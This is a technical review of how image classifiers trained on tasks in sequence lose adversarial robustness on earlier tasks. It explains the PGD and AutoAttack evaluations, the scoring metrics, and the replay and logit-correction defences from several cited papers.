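# Keeping adversarial robustness while learning tasks in sequence, without a replay buffer

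## Learning in sequence, white-box attacks, and how the two are measured together

Continual learning means training a single model on a series of tasks, one after another, usually with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to classify an input correctly even after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, though some systems would need both. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps learning new roads while people tamper with the road signs.

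Learning tasks in sequence while staying robust to attacks is harder than doing either alone. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, described a "catastrophic forgetting of adversarial robustness", in which a network loses its resistance to attacks on one group of images after it trains on the next. They kept a small store of old images. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, studied the stricter case in which no old data is kept. They found the same loss of robustness, sometimes in networks that still classified the unaltered old images almost perfectly.

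### Tasks, forgetting, and what the model receives at test time

A task sequence is a list of training sets $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_T$. The network trains on $D_1$, then continues training the same weights on $D_2$, and so on. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. It happens because all tasks share the same weights, and the loss computed on $D_2$ contains no penalty for getting worse at the first task. In one run, Ru and colleagues trained a small network, with no measures against forgetting, on ten versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with the pixels shuffled into a different order. At the end, the network classified 36.8% of test images correctly, averaged over the ten tasks. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 66 percentage points since it learned them.

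Remedies fall into three broad kinds. Replay keeps a buffer of examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. Weight constraints use no old data and limit how the weights may change, for instance by penalising changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks. Separate networks avoid the conflict by giving each task its own weights, either by adding new ones as tasks arrive or by using a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights. The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2023) lists hypernetworks among the memory-based methods, with replay, while Krukowski and colleagues place them somewhere between growing the network and constraining its weights.

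Scores also depend heavily on what the model receives at test time. In the task-incremental setting, each test input comes with the number of the task it belongs to. In the class-incremental setting the input comes alone, and the model has to choose among all the classes of all the tasks so far. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with ten classes split into five pairs. Suppose the classes are digits, with 0 and 1 as the first task, 2 and 3 as the second, and so on. A task-incremental model that receives an image of a 4 together with the task number only has to choose between 4 and 5, and a blind guess is right half the time. A class-incremental model has ten options and a blind guess is right one time in ten. (Khan and colleagues also describe a domain-incremental setting, in which the model does not receive the task number but the set of possible answers stays the same throughout.)

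Knowing the task number lets designers reserve parts of the network for each task, usually a separate output layer. Ru and colleagues also gave each task its own first layer in every experiment, so their networks cannot process a test image without the task number. The main experiments of Krukowski and colleagues are task-incremental too. Bai and colleagues trained one classifier over all classes, which is class-incremental. This setting is harder and partly explains their lower scores, so comparing those scores with the other two papers' results does not show which defence is better.

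### The attacker

The attacker here acts at test time and changes only the input, not the training data or the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and every weight, and so can compute gradients through the network as training does. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box test is more demanding in principle, because the attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also use knowledge of the network.

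The attacker can change each input value by at most ε, called the radius. For an original image $x$ and a change $\delta$, this means $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value $i$, also written as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so papers give the radius as a fraction such as 8/255. At that radius, a pixel of brightness 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all the pixels at once, each by its own amount, so the allowed images form a box around the original.

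Somewhere in that box the attacker hopes to find a point that the network misclassifies. The usual guide is the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the same quantity that training pushes down, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. The attacker pushes it up. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

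$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is close to linear near $x$, a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$, which makes the total rise about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so even tiny gradients add up to a large rise in the loss.

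Over the whole width of the box the loss is rarely a straight line, though, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the box back to its nearest edge. Bai and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255. Seven steps in the same direction would move a pixel by 14/255, and the projection cuts that back to 8/255. The attack often starts from a random point in the box, and a careful attacker runs it several times from different starting points.

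To test how much such restarts matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find examples with much higher loss than those PGD finds. If that is right, a network that resists PGD should also resist other gradient attacks.

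That conjecture is behind adversarial training, the standard defence, which means training on attacked versions of the training examples. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the worst allowed change to each example, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low on the changed examples. Each training step runs PGD (or FGSM, which is weaker but needs less computation) on the current batch, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. Networks trained this way have kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under the strongest attacks tried on them. In a task sequence with no stored data, the distribution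 $\mathcal{D}$ in the formula covers only the current task, so the objective does not limit the worst-case loss on earlier tasks.

### AutoAttack

When PGD fails to break a network, the network may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overstated results to researchers fixing the step size in advance and almost always using PGD to maximize the cross-entropy loss.

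The trouble with cross-entropy is easiest to see in its gradient. A classifier produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_i$, and turns them into probabilities $p_i$ that sum to one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, every coefficient in this expression is close to zero, and the computer rounds the whole gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions or making it more robust. Croce and Hein show a CIFAR-10 network with this problem that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but adding other attacks reduced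 it to 40.22%.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving it restarts from the best point it has found.
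- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})$, where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick of the previous paragraph does not work on it. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
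- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, where the PGD variants look for the highest loss inside the box.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and so it can succeed where a network's gradients are useless.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published defences without random components, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so their own PGD evaluation had been nearly right, but another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench, which covered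 more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it, uses it to score each one.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, partly because no attack can prove that a network is robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. It is only an upper limit on the share that no change within that radius could defeat, because a successful change may exist even if the attack fails to find it. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no change within the radius can alter the correct answer, using techniques such as interval bound propagation, which passes the whole box of allowed inputs through the network at once. The two limits can be close. For one handwritten-digit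 network in Croce and Hein's survey, 93.96% of images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack and 93.32% were certified. Usually the gap is much wider, or only robust accuracy is available.

### Scoring memory and robustness together

Two formulas do most of the work in this field. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks once the last one is done:

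$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{T,t}.$$

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it, and averages the differences:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,t} - R_{t,t}\big).$$

A negative value means forgetting. A positive one means that later training helped the earlier tasks, which does happen, though rarely by much.

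Ru and colleagues apply both formulas twice, once to the ordinary test images and once to attacked ones. The attacker needs the current network to make the attacked images, because the weights have changed since the task was learned, and the most damaging perturbation of each image will have changed with them. Reusing attacked images from an earlier stage would make the test weaker than a white-box one.

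Take three tasks, with invented numbers. Each row of the table is a point in training, and each cell is an accuracy in percent.

| After training on | Task 1, clean | Task 2, clean | Task 3, clean | Task 1, attacked | Task 2, attacked | Task 3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98 | – | – | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 97 | 98 | – | 45 | 80 | – |
| Task 3 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

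On clean images the network has hardly forgotten anything. Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 fell from 98% to 97%, so backward transfer is $((97-98)+(97-98))/2 = -1$ point, and average accuracy is $(97+97+98)/3 = 97.3\%$. Under attack, task 1 fell from 80% to 20% and task 2 from 80% to 40%, so backward transfer is $((20-80)+(40-80))/2 = -50$ points, and average accuracy is $(20+40+80)/3 = 46.7\%$. The network reached 80% accuracy under attack on each task when it learned it, but later lost most of its robustness on the first two, which tests on clean images alone would miss.

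Real networks can stay accurate on clean images from old tasks while losing their robustness on them. Ru and colleagues tested two existing methods on the shuffled digits, each combined with a defence that flattens the loss around the training examples. GEM stores a few old examples and uses them to correct the direction of each update. GPM allows only updates that leave the network's outputs on old tasks roughly unchanged. On clean images, both had a backward transfer of −0.01, a drop of one percentage point. Under AutoAttack, it was −0.11 for GPM and −0.73 for GEM. GEM's final average accuracy was 96.4% on clean images, 75.5% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

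Backward transfer can also be misleading in the other direction. A network that was never robust has no robustness to lose, so its robust backward transfer will be close to zero. Bai and colleagues trained iCaRL, a well-known replay method, with no defence and measured 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would count as no forgetting under the formula. Backward transfer and average accuracy therefore need to be reported together. For robustness, a high average accuracy is more informative, because a network cannot reach it while forgetting most of what it learned.

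Krukowski and colleagues report average accuracy under each attack but backward transfer only for clean images, so their tables don't directly show the size of any robust forgetting in their method. Their backward transfer columns also appear to mix units. Ru and colleagues write backward transfer as a fraction, which cannot go below −1, and Krukowski and colleagues copy those fractions into their tables. But their own values include −5.29 and −7.33 in some experiments, so these are almost certainly in percentage points. On Split CIFAR-100, for example, they list −0.41 for one version of SHIELD and −0.13 for the method of Ru and colleagues. As printed, SHIELD forgets about three times as much, but if the units differ as they seem to, it lost only 0.41 percentage points while the other method lost 13.

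### The benchmarks

Ru and colleagues used four task sequences, and Krukowski and colleagues used the same four plus a fifth. Two of the shared sequences come from MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels in a fixed random order for each task. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but every task is equally hard for a fully connected network because it doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle for each task. In both sequences, the ten possible answers stay the same and only the appearance of the digits changes.

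The other three each split a larger photograph collection into groups of classes, with each class appearing in only one task. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes into ten tasks of ten. Split miniImageNet uses part of the large ImageNet collection. Krukowski and colleagues divide it into 20 tasks of five classes but use only the first ten, to match the sequence of Ru and colleagues. TinyImageNet, the addition, has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels. Krukowski and colleagues split it into 40 tasks of five classes, by far the longest sequence of the five, but they report results for a single random seed and compare only two methods on it.

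| Benchmark | Tasks | Classes per task | Correct by guessing | AutoAttack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 10 | 10% | 20/255 |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 | 10 | 10% | 20/255 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 2/255 |
| Split miniImageNet | 10 | 5 | 20% | 2/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 5 | 20% | 2/255 |

The guessing column assumes the task-incremental setting. It helps in reading clean scores, where 20% on Split miniImageNet means the network has learned nothing useful or has forgotten it. Under attack, the score can fall below the guessing level, even to zero, because the attacker steers the network away from the right answer.

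The radii are smaller than usual for the field. Most of the CIFAR networks in Croce and Hein's survey were tested at 8/255, four times the radius in the table, and the MNIST networks at 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77/255. Ru and colleagues say they lowered the radius because, at the usual values, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness on a task after learning only two or three more.

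## Why learning a new task destroys robustness on old ones

A classifier with two inputs shows how robustness on an old task can disappear while accuracy stays the same. Let the input be $x=(x_1,x_2)$ and the weights $w=(w_1,w_2)$. The classifier computes the score $w\cdot x = w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input with label $y$, the margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the output is correct.

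As in FGSM, the most damaging change moves every input value by the full ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_1|+\varepsilon|w_2|$, so the worst case, or robust margin, is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the robust margin is positive, no change within the radius can flip the answer.

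Take an input $x=(1,0)$ from the first task, with label +1 and ε = 0.3. After the first task the weights are $(1,0)$, so the clean margin is 1 and the robust margin is $1-0.3\cdot 1=0.7$. Suppose the second task depends on the second input value, and training on it moves the weights to $(1,3)$. The score of the old input is still $1\cdot 1+3\cdot 0=1$, but its robust margin is now $1-0.3\cdot 4=-0.2$. An attacker can change $(1,0)$ to $(0.7,-0.3)$, which scores $0.7-0.9=-0.2$, so the classifier gets it wrong.

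The second value of the old input is zero, so its weight has no effect on the old score until an attacker makes that value nonzero. Images have many values like this. Suppose an old digit has 300 black background pixels, and a later task gives each of them a weight of just −0.01. The clean score doesn't change, but an attacker who brightens all 300 by 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.9, again from 0.7 to −0.2.

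Protecting the old outputs therefore does not protect the old robustness. The update in the example, $(0,3)$, leaves the old output unchanged. Ru and colleagues derive the same point for networks with many layers. The outputs on old images stay fixed if, at every layer, the weight update multiplied by the old inputs to that layer gives zero. For the gradients with respect to the old images to stay fixed too, the update must also give zero when multiplied by the derivatives of those layer inputs. An update can satisfy the first condition and break the second. In the two-weight classifier, the gradient is $w$ itself, so the second condition would rule out learning anything new. DGP, the method Ru and colleagues built on these conditions, enforces them only approximately.

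### Accuracy that survives and robustness that does not

In a preprint first posted in July 2022, Khan and colleagues made an early measurement of how continual learners behave under attack. They used handwritten digits to test eight methods, including EWC and SI, which penalise changes to important weights; LwF, which keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's; two methods that replay artificial images from a generator; and iCaRL, which stores real images. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, an iterative attack that searches for a very small change that causes a mistake. They ran each experiment 20 times.

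In the task-incremental setting, EWC reached 98.5% average accuracy on clean images. Untargeted attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success, lowered this by 23.6 percentage points with FGSM, 63.1 with PGD and all 98.5 with Carlini-Wagner. LwF reached 99.4% on clean images and lost 14.0, 70.5 and 99.4 points under the same attacks, in the same order. iCaRL, tested in the class-incremental setting, is listed at 90.4% on clean images and 3.7% under PGD. The caption labels the 3.7% as a drop in accuracy, but it is more likely the remaining accuracy, since the paper describes iCaRL as highly vulnerable.

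Khan and colleagues also report that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. Their experiments show that methods for reducing forgetting do not make a network robust. But because none of the networks had any defence, the experiments can't show a network losing robustness it once had.

For that, someone has to train the network to be robust on each task and then follow what happens. Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, did this by combining adversarial training with replay. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and used a radius of 8/255. They measure forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, so a higher number is worse. These are their task-incremental results, with a 20-step PGD attack:

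| Old images available | Clean accuracy | Clean forgetting (points) | Accuracy under PGD | Forgetting under PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stored | 84.49% | 10.23 | 44.30% | 36.89 |
| 5,120 stored | 91.24% | 2.56 | 56.59% | 19.34 |
| All (tasks trained together) | 94.80% | – | 74.63% | – |

With 5,120 stored images, clean accuracy is within four points of that of a network trained on everything at once. Accuracy under attack is still 18 points short, so preserving robustness seems to require far more old data than preserving clean accuracy.

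The gap can be wider when no old data is available. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a version of LwF with adversarial training on photographs of house numbers, split into five tasks of two digits each. After the last task, it classified 58.02% of clean images correctly and 5.01% under PGD. This version keeps the network's outputs for old classes stable only on unaltered images. As in the two-weight example, it doesn't constrain them on images an attacker has changed.

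### How attacked images speed up forgetting

Adversarial training can make forgetting worse. Training on an image with the cross-entropy loss lowers the logit of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network currently gives that class. In the class-incremental setting, the wrong classes for a new image include all the old ones. An attack on a new image raises the probability of wrong classes, and some of that probability goes to old classes, so training on the attacked image can lower their logits further.

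Suppose "aeroplane" is an old class and the network is now learning ships. To use invented numbers, it might give a clean picture of a ship a 5% probability of being an aeroplane, and an attacked version 60%. Training on the attacked version pushes the aeroplane logit down twelve times as hard. After thousands of such images, the network generally gives the aeroplane class low scores, even for images of real aeroplanes. Training on stored images of aeroplanes raises the logit again, but there are few of these images.

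Measurements by Mi and colleagues support this. With 200 stored images in the class-incremental setting, adding adversarial training raised forgetting on clean images from 60.00 to 80.58 points and cut clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. Attacked images also consistently produced larger gradients than clean images during training, but this is weaker evidence because the size of a gradient combines the updates to all classes and doesn't separate out the old ones.

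Their best evidence comes from a remedy that adjusts the logits so that training on attacked new images lowers the scores of old classes less. They tested it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's answers to clean and attacked images. Clean forgetting fell from 77.25 to 21.76 points. In the task-incremental setting, it rose slightly with the same adjustment, from 8.10 to 10.86. That makes sense if the lowering of old classes' scores causes the forgetting. A model that knows the task number compares an old class only with others from the same task, so lowering all of their scores together changes few answers.

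Cho and colleagues describe the same conflict in distillation, which trains the new network to reproduce the previous network's outputs. Distillation is meant to keep the logits of old classes unchanged, but the loss on attacked new images pushes them down. On Split CIFAR-10, they tested three distillation methods designed for robustness, with no stored data. Backward transfer under PGD was between −71.8 and −72.8 points, about the same as the −72.4 for adversarial training with no protection against forgetting.

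### Too few old images to train against

Replay with adversarial training also has to attack the stored images, which it does using the current network's gradients. If the network trains on the same 200 old images repeatedly, it overfits to them. The gradients around those images, and therefore the attacks, then depend on quirks of those particular images. The network learns to resist changes in some directions but remains vulnerable in others that would matter for old images in general.

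Mi and colleagues measured this by computing the cosine similarity between the gradients of a network trained in sequence and those of a robust network trained on all tasks together. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was higher with 5,120 stored images than with 200, but far from 1 in both cases.

They call the problem gradient obfuscation, a term that usually refers to networks that look robust only because PGD cannot use their gradients. That does not seem to be happening here, because with 200 stored images in the class-incremental setting, accuracy was about the same under PGD (17.86%) as under AutoAttack (16.94%), which includes an attack that uses no gradients. The distorted gradients seem to weaken the training rather than the test. It is unclear how much of the lost robustness they explain, since two networks with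 different training histories would have different gradients anyway, and a network with fewer stored images also forgets more.

The new task can also have too little data, because adversarial training generally needs more examples than ordinary training and each task supplies only a fraction of the full dataset. Cho and colleagues tested this by adding more varied distortions of the training images to their method, FLAIR. On Split CIFAR-10 with no stored data, accuracy under PGD rose from 18.42% to 22.42%, but backward transfer under attack got slightly worse, from −22.09 to −24.66 points. More varied data apparently helps the network become robust but does little to stop it losing that robustness later.

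### The loss of flatness around old images

Networks that have learned to resist attacks tend to have a flat loss surface around their training images, which means that the loss changes little as the image moves around within the allowed box. Cho and colleagues found that this flatness disappears around old images as the network learns new classes. Their analysis starts from an approximation of how a small change δ affects the network's output:

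$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}\mathbf{H}(x)\,\delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ is the slope at the original image, and the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ describes how the slope changes nearby. Clean accuracy depends only on the first term, $f(x)$. Robustness also depends on the gradient and Hessian terms, which training on new classes can change even if $f(x)$ stays the same. The two-weight classifier has no curvature, so only its slope changed, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,3)$.

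Cho and colleagues define gradient forgetting as the average distance between the final network's gradients on old test images and the gradients just after it learned the task:

$$\text{GF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|_2\big].$$

Here $f_i$ is the network after task $i$, and $f_T$ is the final one. In the two-weight example the gradient moved by $(0,3)$, so gradient forgetting would be 3. Hessian forgetting is the same calculation for the Hessians.

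The table gives their results on Split CIFAR-10 with no stored data. Every method used adversarial training, and the last column is backward transfer under PGD.

| Method | Gradient forgetting | Hessian forgetting | Robust backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 1.641 | 2.184 | −72.36 |
| EWC | 1.834 | 2.841 | −58.98 |
| LwF, multi-class version | 0.994 | 1.204 | −34.05 |
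| FLAIR | 0.582 | 0.665 | −22.09 |

Methods whose gradients changed less generally lost less robustness. EWC is an exception. Its gradients changed the most of the four methods, but it lost less robustness than adversarial training alone. Its final accuracy under PGD was only 8.47%, about half that of adversarial training alone, so the smaller loss does not make EWC the more robust method.

Both measures record change rather than steepness, so a surface that became flatter would also score as forgetting. Cho and colleagues looked at steepness more directly by plotting the loss around images, along an attack direction and a random direction, before and after the network learned a task. The surface stayed flatter with FLAIR than with an adversarially trained iCaRL.

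The FLAIR paper presents the link between flatness and lost robustness as a hypothesis. Its closest test of the link is an experiment that removes the FLAIR term that keeps the difference between clean and attacked outputs stable. Without this term, gradient forgetting rose from 0.582 to 0.964, backward transfer worsened from −22.09 to −28.41 points, and accuracy under PGD fell from 18.42% to 16.60%. These effects are modest next to the 72 points that adversarial training loses on its own. Much of that larger loss is ordinary forgetting. In the paper's class-incremental experiments on CIFAR-100, most methods could no longer recognise even clean images from the first task after learning the second, and a network has no robustness on images that it gets wrong without an attack.

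All of these tests let the attacker compute a new attack on the updated network, where an old attack may no longer work. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed attacks on the first version of a network and tried them on every version as it learned CIFAR-100. Each attack was meant to produce one chosen wrong answer. A standard gradient attack succeeded 21.64% of the time on average. Their own method, which targets general features of the chosen class, raised this to 50.07%, at a large radius of 32/255.

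## Storing old examples or adding networks

Adversarial training makes a network robust around the images it trains on, so the most direct way to keep it robust on old images is to keep some of them. With a replay buffer $M$, the min-max objective for task $t$ covers the current data $D_t$ and the stored examples together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t\cup M}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

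The attack on a stored image uses the current weights, so it finds weaknesses created by training on the new task, and the next update can repair them. Without old images, a method has to protect robustness on earlier tasks indirectly, by limiting changes to the weights or outputs. It also can't check whether this protection is working by attacking old images during training.

Mi and colleagues measured how much stored images help on Split CIFAR-10. When the model knew the task, storing 200 images raised its accuracy under PGD from 27.71% to 44.30%. In the class-incremental setting, 200 images raised it only from 15.65% to 17.86%. Storing 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, raised it to 27.28%, compared with 50.93% for a network trained on all tasks together. Much of the research on buffers tries to make small ones more effective.

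### Finding unlabelled images that resemble the old ones

The images in a buffer can be used as search queries to find more data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, stored 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 10 per class for CIFAR-100. Before each new task, their method searches a large public collection for unlabelled images whose features are closest to those of the stored images. It retrieves 5,000 per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, as many as each class had in the original training set.

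These images have no labels, so the previous version of the network provides the targets. The new network has to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the old network gave the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in U}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KD}\big(\rho_{\text{new}}(x+\delta),\,\rho_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of retrieved images, $\rho$ is the class probabilities, and KD measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Chen and colleagues can also add a TRADES term, which compares the new network's predictions on attacked images with its own predictions on clean images instead of the old network's.

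The network has two output layers on top of the same features. One trains on batches with equal numbers of images from each class, which helps it remember old classes. The other trains on random batches, which contain mostly images from new classes. The final prediction combines the outputs of both layers.

Chen and colleagues tested several versions on five class-incremental tasks, using a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255. Every version used adversarial training on the labelled images.

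| Version | Accuracy under PGD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Distillation on clean unlabelled images | 10.81% |
| Distillation on attacked unlabelled images | 21.67% |
| The same, with the TRADES term | 23.86% |
| The same, with both output layers combined | 40.15% |
| All tasks trained together | 40.39% |

Training on a few stored images alone gave 13.71%, and distillation on clean images did worse. The best version came within a quarter of a point of joint training, which Chen and colleagues treat as an upper limit. But that limit looks low, since Mi and colleagues reached 50.93% by joint training with the same architecture, radius and number of attack steps. Combining the output layers added more than 16 of the 40 points, and a PGD score alone cannot rule out that this simply made the gradients harder to use. On CIFAR-100, the best version reached 14.78%, against 21.68% for joint training.

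Storing more images still raised robust accuracy, even with thousands of unlabelled images. In a version that matches internal features instead of class probabilities, robust accuracy was 17.30% with 10 stored images per class, 21.89% with 20 and 24.67% with 100.

### Mixing old images with new ones

Bai and colleagues used no outside data. They stored 2,000 images and divided them equally among the classes seen so far, which leaves 200 per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred. They chose images close to the average of their class, as iCaRL does, but they argue that robustness depends more on images near the boundary between classes, where a small change to the image can change the model's prediction.

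Their method, task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), makes boundary images by mixing. On each pass through the training data, it records which images the network gets wrong under attack. It then pairs an old image $x_o$ from that list with a new one $x_n$ and blends both the pixels and the labels:

$$\bar{x}=\lambda x_o+(1-\lambda)x_n,\qquad \bar{y}=\lambda y_o+(1-\lambda)y_n,$$

with λ between 0.45 and 0.55. If λ is 0.48, for example, a pixel with brightness 100 in a cat picture and 200 in a ship picture becomes 152, and the label becomes 48% cat and 52% ship. The network trains on attacked versions of these blends alongside attacked versions of the ordinary images.

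The table compares TABA with plain replay and two alternatives on CIFAR-10. All four use adversarial training and a radius of 8/255. Mixup is an older method that blends any two images in any proportion.

| Method | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with adversarial training | 36.83% | 16.71% | 60.36% |
| The same, with some boundary images in the buffer | 36.91% | 10.88% | 66.52% |
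| Mixup | 33.11% | 20.36% | 46.96% |
| TABA | 38.41% | 19.74% | 65.97% |

TABA scored three points higher than plain replay under AutoAttack and more than five points higher on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack but 1.5 points lower on clean images. Mixup was slightly more robust than TABA on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower.

It is less clear that boundary images are the reason. When Bai and colleagues turned Mixup into TABA one step at a time, restricting it to misclassified images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.36% to 15.45%. Pairing old images with new ones then raised it only to 15.87%, and narrowing the range for λ raised it to 19.74%. Clean accuracy improved at every step. Storing boundary images hurt robustness even more, cutting accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points. The PGD score barely changed, so a test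 with PGD alone would have missed the drop.

### Correcting the logits and choosing what to store

Mi and colleagues modified replay by adding the logit correction mentioned earlier, which protects the scores of old classes, and a rule for choosing which images to keep.

During training, the correction subtracts an amount $v_i$ from the logit $h_i$ of each class before computing the loss:

$$h_i^{\text{lc}}=h_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\!\Big(\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\Big)-\alpha_i ,$$

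where $n_i$ is the number of training images available for class $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable offset. Old classes have few images, so their $v_i$ is large. Suppose aeroplanes are an old class with 100 stored images and ships a new class with 5,000. Ignoring the offset, the correction lowers the aeroplane logit by $\log 50\approx 3.9$ relative to the ship logit, which divides the odds of "aeroplane" against "ship" by 50. If an attacked picture of a ship originally had a 60% probability of being an aeroplane and 40% of being a ship, the corrected probability of an aeroplane is about 3%. The push on the aeroplane logit is proportional to this probability, so it shrinks by a factor of about 20.

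On a stored picture of an aeroplane, the correction makes the ship probability larger, and training pushes the ship logit down harder. The offset strengthens both effects. Mi and colleagues set the offset to 3.5. In their supplementary materials, doubling it cut accuracy under PGD from 18.58% to 13.89% because the network had trouble learning the new task.

For classes that have not arrived yet, $n_i=0$ would make $v_i$ infinite, so Mi and colleagues use the average $v$ of all the classes seen so far. Their output layer has a unit for every future class from the start, and this adjustment keeps training from suppressing those units too strongly before their classes arrive.

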